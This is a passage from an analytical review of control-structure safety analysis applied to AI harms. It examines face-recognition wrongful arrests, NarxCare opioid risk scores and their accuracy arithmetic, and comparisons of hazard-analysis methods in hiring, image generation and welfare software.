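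Each link in the scenario suggests a requirement. The team must measure how often searches implicate innocent people, and the software must show investigators this information. Investigators must find evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, and must tell the court how they found him. All four trace back to the wrongful warrant, and through it to the loss of justice. They can be met in different ways. For example, a department could get independent evidence from phone records, fingerprints or a proper check of the suspect's alibi.

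Jatho and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their analysis yields such scenarios "mechanically, without the need for unstructured reflection". Their tables do connect the missing measure to false confidence and wrongful warrants, but none of the 32 unsafe control actions involves a witness, so someone on the team had to know, or guess, that a lineup can mislead. The method is still useful because it prompts analysts to look for that knowledge and gives them a place to record it.

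### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

To show why a high accuracy figure may not be reassuring, Jatho and colleagues imagine software that is 99.9% accurate and used on each of about 5.4 million adults in New York City:

5,400,000 × 0.001 = 5,400 people misidentified.

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that somebody runs one search for every adult in the city, that the average error rate is 0.1%, and that every error identifies the wrong person. In practice, some errors are missed matches, which may let a culprit go free but don't implicate anyone.

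The number of searches is a better starting point, because police don't search for every adult. The FBI division that Jatho and colleagues cite received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019. If 0.1% of those searches had identified the wrong person, the total would have been about 153 misidentifications. Fewer would have led to arrests, because investigators drop some leads.

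The error rate itself may also be far too low. Jatho and colleagues quote a company's claim of more than 99% accuracy, for which they cite a US government test of verification. In verification, software compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. A police search compares one photo with an entire database, which creates many more opportunities for error. If the software wrongly matches a fraction f of pairs of different people, a search through N strangers produces on average

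false matches = N × f.

With f = 0.001 and a database of 5.4 million, a single search would produce 5,400 false matches. To average one false match per search, the developers would have to set the threshold strictly enough to lower f to about 1 in 5.4 million.

Another of the 21 hazards is that the culprit may not be in the database. Suppose the software always returns its best candidate, the culprit is in the database half the time, and the software ranks him first in 99% of those cases. The top candidate is then the right person in only 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of searches. A threshold helps by letting the software return nobody when no face is similar enough, but a close lookalike will still pass.

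High accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. If the software is 99.9% accurate for one group and 99.0% accurate for another, the error rate is ten times as high for the second group. Jatho and colleagues are therefore right that such figures don't establish safety, though their figure of 5,400 is not an estimate of how many people police misidentify.

### Arrests that resemble the scenario

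The case of Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, closely resembles the scenario. Police arrested him in August 2024 because they believed he had tried to lure a child away at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The following account comes largely from the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represents Dillon in a suit filed in June 2026, so the police may dispute parts of this account.

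An employee of the sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance photos through face recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the similarity score was 93%. The score measures only how alike two images are, but an officer could easily read it as a 93% chance that Dillon was the culprit. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo from a lineup, and police obtained a warrant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

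The case differs from the scenario in what the police knew. Dillon had told them he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of licence plate records had not found his car near the restaurant. An employee had also described the culprit as a regular customer. The suit alleges that police left all this out of their warrant application. If so, the investigators had feedback that could have corrected their mistake, but they didn't pass it on to the court. A better display of the similarity score might have made the officers more cautious, but it wouldn't have given the court the missing evidence.

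In other cases the information got worse as it passed from one person to the next. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, describes how Maryland police came to seek Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, for bank fraud. A bank investigator sent a camera image to an email list, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the culprit as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. This made the anonymous search look like an earlier police identification. No witness confirmed the identification, but officers compared the photos themselves and thought they looked similar. Williams spent six months in jail.

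Yu and Wessler of the ACLU list 14 such arrests in the US, and the organisation's count had reached 15 by June 2026. At least seven of the 14 involved a lineup tainted by the software's result. In several cases, police ignored evidence that should have stopped them. New Jersey officers arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the photo was visibly not pregnant. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) found that the justice system had failed an innocent person at nearly every step.

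These cases can't show how common wrongful arrests are, because nobody knows how many searches led to them and people may never learn that software was involved in their arrest. The cases show that the scenario is realistic, but offer little evidence for its first link, a development team that failed to define social success. The reports trace the arrests mainly to what police did with a match. Most of the known mistakes therefore occurred in the part of the system that Jatho and colleagues analyse least.

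Yu and Wessler also report that most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, and that studies have found higher false match rates for people of colour. An attribute check could reveal the difference in error rates, and an outcome check the difference in arrests. But making the software equally accurate for everyone would still leave the tainted lineup in place, and those known to have been wrongly arrested include white people.

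### Police rules and their limits

Many departments already forbid arrests based on face recognition alone. According to the complaint in a recent Kentucky case, the Florence police department had such a policy, but a detective relied on a match anyway and arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his suit proceed (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused the detective immunity at this stage.

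The ruling addresses a match with no other evidence, so it may not help someone like Dillon, because police could point to a witness. Detroit's rule goes further. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man its officers wrongly arrested, they may no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Yu and Wessler write that Indiana has put a similar protection into law. Detroit's rule is almost exactly the requirement that the four questions produced for the investigator, but the city adopted it after a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, and STPA is supposed to identify such requirements beforehand. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology. A ban removes the hazard of a false match but also prevents police from using face recognition to find a culprit.

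Rules also depend on training. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports on a Nevada suit that depends on how police trained their officers and on the police's reliance on a private security system. Jatho and colleagues list poor training among their hazards and link it to all nine losses. But their tables omit a police department's failure to train its officers from the unsafe control actions, because the department is not a developer.

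Lawsuits give police departments feedback, but slowly. Louisiana deputies obtained the warrant that led to Randal Quran Reid's arrest in Georgia in November 2022, but the sheriff's office didn't agree to pay him $200,000 until 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025, is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. The software's developers don't automatically learn what went wrong when a police force pays, so they need another way to find out about false matches.

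Courts need feedback too. Yu and Wessler write that the Maryland police who sought Kimberlee Williams concealed the face recognition search when they applied for a warrant. A judge who doesn't know about a face recognition search can't ask whether the other evidence is independent of it. Even a rule as strict as Detroit's therefore depends on officers telling the court how they found the suspect.

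## A worked case: risk scores for prescription drug misuse

Jatho and colleagues made their remark about instrumental and extensional analysis in their other case study, which concerns software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when they decide whether to supply a painkiller. Like a face match, the score is supposed to prompt further inquiry, and the harm depends largely on what a busy professional does with it.

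### Monitoring programmes and NarxCare

Opioids are a family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. Kilby's *Opioids for the Masses* (2016) reports that Americans' use of prescribed opioids rose fourfold from 1999 as medical guidelines put more weight on treating pain. Overdose deaths linked to these drugs also rose fourfold, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of the same research, *Opioids for the masses?* (2015). In 2021, drug overdoses of all kinds killed 106,699 people in the US, and most of these deaths involved an opioid.

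States responded with prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases in which pharmacies record the controlled drugs they dispense, such as opioids, sedatives and stimulants. *The Role of Information in the Market for Opioid Pain Relievers* (2014) says the programmes are meant to inform treatment and to catch illicit prescribing and "doctor shopping", in which a patient gets the same drug from several doctors. Every state now has one, and state law often requires doctors and pharmacists to check it before prescribing or dispensing.

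NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), turns these records into charts and scores. Doctors and pharmacists see them in a state's web portal or in their own record systems. Patients can't see NarxCare, though they can ask the state for the records behind it. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it. Other sources give much higher numbers, such as the 52 of 54 monitoring programmes in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*. These figures may include every programme that runs on Bamboo Health's database software, which more than 40 states and territories use, with or without NarxCare.

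### How the scores work

NarxCare produces two kinds of score, both from 000 to 999. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes how it calculates each.

A Narx Score summarises a patient's exposure to one class of drug: opioids, sedatives or stimulants. For opioids, the software counts the patient's prescribers and pharmacies, the total dose, and the days on which prescriptions from different doctors overlapped. It does this for the last two months, six months, year and two years, converts each figure to a percentile of the state's patients, and averages the four periods. In the manual's example, the averages are 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. The weighted average is

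(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63.

The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, so the patient, who has two, scores 632. The calculation doesn't use machine learning. A patient who takes a high dose exactly as one doctor prescribed it and a patient who collects small doses from many doctors can both score in the middle of the range.

The overdose score does use machine learning, though a simple kind. Bamboo Health fitted a logistic regression, which weighs inputs to separate two groups, to records from one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. The records covered more than 5,000 people who had died of an unintentional overdose and 500,000 patients who had not. Of the ten inputs, a history of medication for opioid addiction has the most weight (30%), followed by the number of high-risk prescriptions (19%), male sex (16%) and the number of pharmacies (10%). Age counts for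 up to 6%. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man whose only recorded prescription is for testosterone scores 320 because of his age and sex.

The weight for sex is puzzling. Bamboo Health writes that it matched the living patients to the dead by age and sex. Men would be as common among the living as among the dead in such a sample, so the sample can't show that men are at greater risk. Bamboo Health cites national death rates in support of the weight, but doesn't explain how the model learned it.

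### Thirty losses and eleven hazards

Jatho and colleagues had no access to a real scoring system, so they worked from public manuals, pharmacy procedures, laws and earlier research. Their team had five ML researchers, a sociologist and a specialist in STPA, the safety method described in the previous section. It included no doctor, pharmacist or patient, which matters because they concede the results depend heavily on which experts take part.

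They began with about 30 losses and reduced them to five groups:

1. death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
2. unequal benefit or harm between social groups
3. social and economic injury, such as a lost job or a damaged reputation
4. worse healthcare, including abandonment by a doctor
5. coercion into crime or unsafe treatment

They then identified 11 hazards and marked which groups of losses each could cause.

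| Hazard | Groups of losses (of 5) |
| --- | --- |
| Score leaked | 5 |
| Score wrongly high | 4 |
| Too many false positives | 4 |
| Doctor abandons patient | 4 |
| Patient doesn't get the most effective treatment | 4 |
| Doctor under-prescribes | 3 |
| Patient gives up on the medical system | 3 |
| Score wrongly low | 2 |
| Too many false negatives | 2 |
| Doctor over-prescribes | 2 |
| Problematic or biased data | 2 |

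The counts don't measure severity. A wrongly low score leads to only two groups of losses, but one person's death may matter more than several people's inconvenience. Abandonment also appears as both a hazard and a loss, so tracing one to the other adds no information.

The longer list contains some mistakes about NarxCare. It includes paying in cash, a prior arrest and a history of sexual assault as factors that could raise a patient's score, but Bamboo Health states that payment method is not an input and that NarxCare has never contained criminal or sexual assault histories. A team with access to the system could have corrected these mistakes quickly.

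Jatho and colleagues found seven control loops in the wider health system and analysed two of them, patient care and the developers' data decisions. Of the 13 unsafe control actions, nine belong to the developers. The other four concern patient care, where the only control action they examine is the risk score itself:

| Problem with the score | What can follow |
| --- | --- |
| Missing | The doctor reads it as zero and over-prescribes to someone prone to addiction |
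| Provided | The doctor abandons the patient or withholds the best treatment, and the patient gives up on medicine |
| Too low | The doctor over-prescribes and misses a patient at risk |
| Too high | The doctor under-prescribes or abandons the patient |

The second row is the most interesting because it applies even when the score is accurate. The first row may be wrong in its details but right about the danger. Jatho and colleagues write that a missing score defaults to zero, but according to the 2024 manual, NarxCare displays "OOO" (three letter Os) when it lacks the data for a score. The lowest possible score is 000, so a doctor in a hurry could easily miss the difference.

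They mark bad timing as not applicable, which seems hasty. A Narx Score covers the previous two years, so a patient who needed several doctors after a car accident may still have a raised score long after recovering. The bigger omission is a row for the doctor's decision to prescribe, taper or stop a drug, which is the step that actually hurts or helps the patient.

### From a high score to illegal supply

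Jatho and colleagues argue that doctors and pharmacists trying to protect a patient can drive them towards more dangerous behaviour. Their paper only outlines the case, so the details below are invented, but the scoring follows Bamboo Health's manual.

A woman with chronic back pain has taken the same dose of an opioid for years, from one doctor and one pharmacy. Her doctor retires, and her new doctor sees a raised risk score. He doesn't know her, worries about an overdose, and declines to continue the prescription. Over the next two months, two other doctors each give her a short supply, which she collects from two new pharmacies because her original pharmacy has started to refuse her.

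This search raises her score further. On the manual's example scales, going from one prescriber and one pharmacy to three of each adds 5.7 points to the weighted average, or about 57 points to the three-digit score, even if her total dose hasn't changed. The next doctor is therefore more likely than the last to refuse her. The score is working as designed, but it now partly measures the effect of earlier refusals.

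In pain and withdrawal, she buys pills from a dealer. They may contain fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, and no pharmacist checks the dose. The monitoring database doesn't record illegal purchases, so her score starts to fall as her old prescriptions age. The state counts one fewer opioid patient. The doctor who refused her never learns what happened, so has no reason to act differently next time.

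If she dies, her death could even make the score look more accurate. Bamboo Health trained its overdose model by matching death records to prescription histories. If it retrained the model on recent deaths, hers would be further evidence that patients who use many pharmacies are likely to die, even though she went to the others because the first one refused her.

A doctor must therefore examine a patient's history before acting on a score, and arrange other treatment before stopping a long-term prescription. Somebody must also find out what happens to patients afterwards, which no part of NarxCare does at present.

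Evidence supports parts of this path. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, cite research in which some doctors used monitoring data to justify refusing treatment or discharging patients. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes Wired's story of a Michigan student with endometriosis whom doctors turned away in July 2020 despite excruciating pain. But such accounts can't show how often doctors turn patients away because of a score rather than the prescription list beneath it. Jatho and colleagues also don't estimate how many abandoned patients turn to illegal drugs.

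### A doctor's ratings and one patient's care

The other path begins with the doctor's record. Jatho and colleagues point out that the combined scores of all a doctor's patients put pressure on her that can affect her decisions about a single patient. She may refuse that patient the most effective treatment to protect her own ratings.

Suppose 10 of a doctor's 200 opioid patients have high scores, or 5%, while her colleagues average 4%. A man who needs a high dose after major surgery asks to become her patient. If she accepts him, her share rises to 11 of 201, or 5.5%. If she refuses him and drops two high-scoring patients, it falls to 8 of 198, or 4.0%, and she looks average. This calculation leaves out the man's pain and his risk of overdose.

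The dropped patients still need a doctor. Any doctor who accepts them will look worse than average, and so has a reason to drop them too. Eventually the doctors most willing to treat difficult pain have the worst ratings. Jatho and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Programmes report on individual doctors. According to *PDMP in Practice* (Kiefer, 2026), Alabama sends prescribers a quarterly report and provides overdose scores for all patients. The state adds a disclaimer that the report is "strictly informational", but a doctor may still wonder who else reads the report. Bamboo Health does not intend NarxCare for police use, but each state decides who can access its monitoring data. McElfresh and colleagues write that law enforcement was among the original users.

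This path is probably the best argument for control-structure analysis in the case study, because it can harm patients even if every score is accurate and fair. But it doesn't come from the tables of unsafe control actions, which contain no medical board, state official or report on a doctor. The original list of losses includes doctors' licences and insurance costs, but the shorter list doesn't name them. Jatho and colleagues seem to have noticed the pressure while drawing the system and then left it out of the formal analysis.

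### The goal and the target

The stated goal of the scores is to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but Jatho and colleagues write that the software's target is to minimise diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. They give this mismatch the most prominence. Reducing diversion saves lives only if people who can no longer get diverted pills don't replace them with something more dangerous. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had a similar flaw.

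The claim doesn't fit the overdose score, which Bamboo Health trained on overdose deaths. Jatho and colleagues themselves quote state manuals that call the score's variables "predictive of unintentional overdose death". The claim fits the Narx Scores somewhat better. They have no training target, but they count doctors, pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions, which an investigator would look for in a case of doctor shopping. The claim also fits the monitoring programmes, which *Essays in Health Economics* (White, 2019) describes as a policy intended to restrict diversion.

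A subtler problem with the overdose score is that it was trained to identify people who resemble those who died, whereas a doctor needs to know whether changing a prescription would make this patient safer. If a former patient dies from street fentanyl, that counts as an overdose death, but a doctor couldn't have prevented it by refusing a prescription, and an earlier refusal may have contributed to it.

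Jatho and colleagues concede that others had already identified the mismatch between goal and target. They add that, using STPA, they found it in the first steps, while earlier researchers needed substantial effort. This is weak evidence for the method, since the team had read the earlier research and knew what to look for.

### A thousand flags

For error rates, Jatho and colleagues rely on Kilby, who tested models built from the same kinds of data and inputs as the most common scores. They report that among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true cases, and that this top 1% contained 37% of all true cases. For 100,000 patients, this means:

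- flagged: 1,000
- correctly flagged: 1,000 × 0.11 = 110
- wrongly flagged: 890
- true cases in total: 110 / 0.37 ≈ 297
- true cases missed: 297 − 110 = 187

The model's false positive rate is low in the usual sense of the term, since it wrongly flags 890 of about 99,700 people who are not true cases, or 0.9%. Jatho and colleagues call the rate prohibitively high, but the high figure is the share of flags that are wrong (89%). That share is high because true cases are rare. In a New York Times article archived by the AI Incident Database, Kilby compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack. A random 1,000 patients would include only three true cases, while the 1,000 the model flags include 110, which is about 37 times better than chance.

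Whether that is acceptable depends on what doctors do next. *Explain these Additional Risk Indicators*, guidance for NarxCare users in North Dakota, suggests that doctors consider prescribing naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, to a patient who has overdosed before. Offering naloxone to 890 people who don't need it costs some money and may embarrass some of them, but taking away their painkillers could do serious harm.

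Some of the 890 may also be true cases that nobody recorded. A survey of 1,470 primary care clinicians, reported in Psychiatric News' *Primary Care Professionals See More Opioid Misuse Than They Record* (2026), found that they don't always document the misuse they recognise. Any model checked against medical records will therefore look less accurate than it is.

Bamboo Health gives much better figures for its overdose score. In the training data, it reports a precision of 77%, a recall of 71% and a specificity of 79%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients that it leaves alone. Precision also depends on how common the outcome is:

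precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of patients who have the outcome. With Bamboo Health's recall and specificity, the formula gives:

| Share of patients with the outcome | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 77% |
| 11% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% |

The reported 77% is therefore correct only for a group in which half the patients have died of an overdose, and no doctor has such a group of patients. In Bamboo Health's full training table, about 1% had died. Even among those who scored 500 or more, only 12% had died (1,824 of 14,758).

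The score did much worse in a second state. Patients there who scored 500 or more had died only slightly more often than the sample as a whole, 1.7% against 1.3%. Bamboo Health cautions that few patients in this sample had such high scores, and only about 30 of them had died. It also reports a recall of 75% and a specificity of 73% for the second state, but these figures are hard to reconcile with its own table. A cut-off of 300 flags 300 of the 400 patients who died, which is a recall of 75%, but it also flags 20,000 of the 31,200 survivors, which is a specificity of only 36%.

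Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the overdose score from Bamboo Health's published description. Using California's monitoring database and a set of insurance claims, they reached a precision of 1% to 32%, while Bamboo Health reports roughly 75%. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing, or that information about the outcome leaked into its training data. They also acknowledge that they predicted addiction treatment and opioid-related diagnoses, while Bamboo Health's score predicts deaths.

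A simpler explanation is how common the outcome was in each dataset. It occurred in about 1% of patients in the California data and about 11% in the claims data. At those rates, the formula above gives precisions of 3% and 30%, close to the ends of the range that Wang and colleagues found. Their results may be evidence less of hidden ingredients than of Bamboo Health's choice to report precision for a sample in which half the patients had the outcome.

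### What the two checks would report

In an attribute check of NarxCare, changing a patient's recorded sex or age would change the overdose score but not the Narx Scores. That dependence may be justified, as it was for race in the cancer model, because men die of overdoses more often. Race is not an input to either kind of score, so changing it would have no effect.

A more thorough check would look for inputs that act as proxies for race. Bamboo Health's manual acknowledges that a patient may have many prescribers because a clinic rotates its staff, or because poor access to care forces them to use emergency departments. If minority patients are more often in these situations, their scores will be higher on average for reasons unrelated to misuse. To test this, an analyst would need each patient's score, race and later outcomes. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of the overdose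 score by subgroup.

An outcome check would start with data on prescriptions and deaths. It could show whether a state's overdose rate changed after the state adopted the score, and whether the change differed between groups. It would miss most of the harm in the two paths. A death certificate doesn't record that a doctor refused the person a prescription eight months earlier, and an analyst would need a separate survey to count untreated pain.

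### Overdose deaths and the programmes

Jatho and colleagues do make one outcome check of their own. They observe that diversion and opioid prescribing fell while overdose deaths rose as every state adopted monitoring. They conclude that the programmes could be causing deaths, the opposite of what everyone intended.

The national trend can't support this, because illegally made fentanyl spread through the American drug supply during the same years and would have raised deaths with or without a database.

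A better approach is to compare states that introduced monitoring at different times. Kilby did this in *The economics of pain management* (2016) and found that the laws reduced the distribution of opioids. White found that monitoring reduced opioid use outside hospitals. In *Unintended Consequences of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2018), Wetzel summarises earlier research as showing that the programmes can reduce overdoses as well as prescribing, but found no published work on their effects on pain and disability.

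This evidence counts against the suggestion that monitoring raised deaths overall. It doesn't rule out that some patients turn to dealers after being refused a prescription, because a programme can save people who would have become addicted and harm people who already depend on the drug. The evidence also concerns laws and databases, which vary a lot. The programmes the Cato Institute calls "modern" are fully electronic and often compulsory to consult, while earlier ones were harder to use. None of these studies isolates the effect of adding a score.

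### The case for the score

In its defence, Bamboo Health says that NarxCare only presents information that doctors and pharmacists can already see, and often have to check. The company publishes the inputs and their weights, and warns repeatedly that nobody should use a score as the sole reason to provide or refuse a drug. Patients who think a doctor has wrongly refused them can complain to the state programme or medical board. The Florida Department of Health's *About NarxCare* tells patients that research has proven the importance of the risk factors and that the scores are there solely to help.

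The scores also have some independent support. Bamboo Health cites a peer-reviewed study, funded by the National Institutes of Health, that found the opioid Narx Score effective as an initial screening tool. In a summary published by Bamboo Health (2022), Gerald Cochran, one of the researchers, calls the score useful for judging whether a patient is at risk of misuse. The study tested whether the score agrees with other measures of misuse, but not whether patients do better when doctors see it.

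Bamboo Health (2022) listed the overdose score under "predictive risk scores" in a product sheet, but the company's current FAQ says the score does not predict overdose deaths. The wording may have legal consequences. Wang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration treats software that gives a risk score for a condition as a medical device, yet NarxCare has not had the review that devices face before sale. The score also leaves out obvious information, such as whether the patient has overdosed before. According to Bamboo Health, Ohio agreed in 2025 to add a separate alert for previous overdoses.

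Bamboo Health's warnings give it little control over how doctors use the score. The company tells doctors not to rely on the score alone, but receives no feedback when they do. Webster, a critic of such tools, said in Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* that a label in a patient's chart can acquire "a false authority".

Still, Jatho and colleagues don't establish whether doctors would judge the same patients worse if they had only a raw list of prescriptions instead of a score. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors see only the list with patients whose doctors also see the score. McElfresh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had evaluated the overdose score's effect on patients. Such a study is feasible, because the health system for US military veterans has run randomised evaluations of a prevention programme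 built around its own opioid risk score, STORM. The STORM system also recommends specific steps to make a patient safer, so a doctor who sees a high score has alternatives to refusing a prescription.

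## Does control-structure analysis find more, and at what cost?

Researchers could test STPA much as they test a risk score. Two teams would analyse the same system, one with STPA and the other with an older method, without knowing about an accident that had already happened there. If only the STPA team predicted the accident, and the same thing happened with other systems, that would be good evidence that STPA finds more.

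Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that, in comparisons with fault trees and other traditional methods, STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, often ones that involved software or in which no part failed. In some cases the analysts didn't know about an earlier accident, and only STPA identified its cause. Those cases are the most persuasive, because the analysts couldn't have worked backwards from the accident. But Leveson and Thomas designed the method, and a longer list is better only if some of the extra scenarios are real. Success with aircraft and reactors also may not carry over to a benefits office, where people disagree about what counts as harm and staff may not follow the written procedures.

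### The same system, two methods

For social harm, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison. It applies both STPA and FMEA to software that generates images from text descriptions. In FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis), which dates from the 1940s, an analyst takes the parts of a system or the steps of a process one at a time and asks how each could go wrong. The paper covers three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image generator with content filters, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product.

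| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining models in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The tie doesn't mean much because neither analysis was complete. The STPA covered only four of six control actions at the first stage, and the FMEA covered only three of seven steps at the last stage. Rismani and colleagues call the lists illustrative, so either total could have been higher if they had continued.

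FMEA and STPA both revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might be unable to generate images of things that matter to them. Rismani and colleagues had found little public discussion of this problem. FMEA also identified a filter that might miss Arabic words written in Latin letters. STPA added another kind of cause, failures between teams, such as ethics staff sending their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Still, FMEA, the older step-by-step method, could find social harms too.

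One person led all six analyses and used the same interviews and workshops for each, so ideas from one method could easily have influenced the other. To validate the results, the researchers compared them with published work. This shows whether other people have worried about the same problems, but not whether the problems occur.

### A guideline for AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. They developed it on three systems: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, Canadian software that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image software. The text-to-image case has the same six losses and number of interviews as the earlier study, so it adds little independent evidence.

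The sepsis case shows how a control diagram can help. If doctors are free to ignore the model's alert, the alert is feedback, and a doctor may dismiss a correct one. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the alert, the software is controlling them, and a doctor may have to treat a healthy baby. The dangers differ even though the model and its accuracy are the same. The analysis also raised the possibility that the data team would choose inputs that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Such a model could look accurate on old records but be nearly useless on the ward, because it would warn doctors about babies they were already worried about.

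The same case shows how an omission at the start can affect the rest of the analysis. The losses listed for the sepsis model are death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of privacy. Neither this list nor the one for insulin includes unequal performance between groups. An analyst could count a missed infection in a minority baby as an injury, but nothing on the list would prompt her to ask whether the model misses infections more often in minority babies, which would be one of the first questions in an attribute check.

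The evidence that PHASE works is mostly its authors' experience of using it. Four graduate students tried an early draft and their feedback improved the wording, but this trial did not test whether people find more hazards with the guideline than without it.

### Two analyses of hiring

Other researchers have borrowed from safety engineering without adopting STPA. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts Preliminary Hazard Analysis, in which engineers list dangers early in a project and rate each by severity and likelihood. In Fairness Hazard Analysis, analysts go through a workflow and ask how unfairness could enter at each step, which later decision it would affect first, and what change to the process would prevent it. Unlike STPA analysts, they don't draw loops of control and feedback.

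Broccia and colleagues tried the method on hiring at a machinery manufacturer and at a school within a Swiss university. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the elements in its hiring process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. These percentages depend on the size of the diagrams, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean a less fair process. The manufacturer's diagram contains 45 activities and decisions and the school's contains 70, so about 12 elements are affected in each. An analyst could lower the percentage by splitting a few steps in two, without making the hiring process fairer.

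Some of the hazards would be hard to find with other methods. The school used a language model to write interview questions, which could favour candidates who had practised with the same model. An attribute check would probably miss this because the advantage doesn't depend on a protected attribute. An outcome check would find it only if somebody had recorded which software each candidate had practised with.

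In *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025) studied a recruitment firm whose software matches candidates with vacancies. They interviewed two recruiters and a developer, then drew a diagram of what information enters and leaves each step of the process. To find out whether it could discriminate by gender, for example, they looked for ways that information about gender could reach a decision.

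They found one way the software could produce a discriminatory outcome, though it concerned location rather than gender. The software adjusts a candidate's score according to the distance from the employer, which could disadvantage some groups if they tend to live in different areas. Other routes to discrimination appeared closed, because the software removes gendered language from CVs and ignores employment dates, so a gap for parental leave can't lower a score. But these safeguards don't affect the recruiter or the client, who both judge candidates themselves. The interviews also showed that recruiters had, in Leveson's terms, a wrong model of the process they were trying to control. They didn't know that the software discards the job description they enter whenever the client has supplied one.

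Brännström and colleagues see no reason to believe that the matching software discriminates by gender, provided that the removal of gendered language works. That is a big assumption, because the software still compares job titles, and men and women often hold different jobs. A score could therefore depend on gender even without gendered words. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows where bias could arise, not whether it does. An attribute check could test for bias through job titles by comparing the scores of men and women with similar qualifications.

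The diagram also can't contain loops that return information to an earlier step. This makes routes easy to trace but rules out the kind of feedback that made the benefits office's software worse each year. To represent that office, an analyst would have to draw each year as a separate part of the diagram.

### A welfare tool on a public register

Some Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. One city's register includes Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant is eligible. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), researchers used the register to map the system, then asked six people to correct and extend the map: two municipal employees, two employees of the ombudsman (who handles citizens' disputes with the city) and two from civil society organisations.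 The researchers used the results in a full STPA.

In one of their scenarios, a government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant. Avola wrongly advises refusal, and the caseworker accepts the advice because she believes the software simply applies the law. The applicant complains. The municipality treats the complaint as a single case, nobody looks for a pattern, and the developers never learn of the problem. The scenario is plausible, but the researchers call the database error hypothetical, and no caseworkers, developers or benefit claimants took part in the mapping.

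A more solid finding came from the city's own assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. A question on the form was which error metrics the city had used, and the city answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city had therefore started using the software without an error rate that an outsider could check. Here control-structure analysis was useful because it showed that an outcome check was missing.

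De Troya and colleagues write that the participants' contributions revealed hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone. That is easy to achieve, because the register gives so little detail that almost any conversation with the staff would add to it. A careful reader of the rights assessment would also have noticed the missing error rate without drawing a diagram, though the city would first have had to give her the document.

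### What organisations already do

Jatho and colleagues claimed that social impact analysis is often only instrumental or extensional, and often ad hoc. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on this from interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. Jatho and Kroll helped write that paper, so the study isn't independent of the later proposal.

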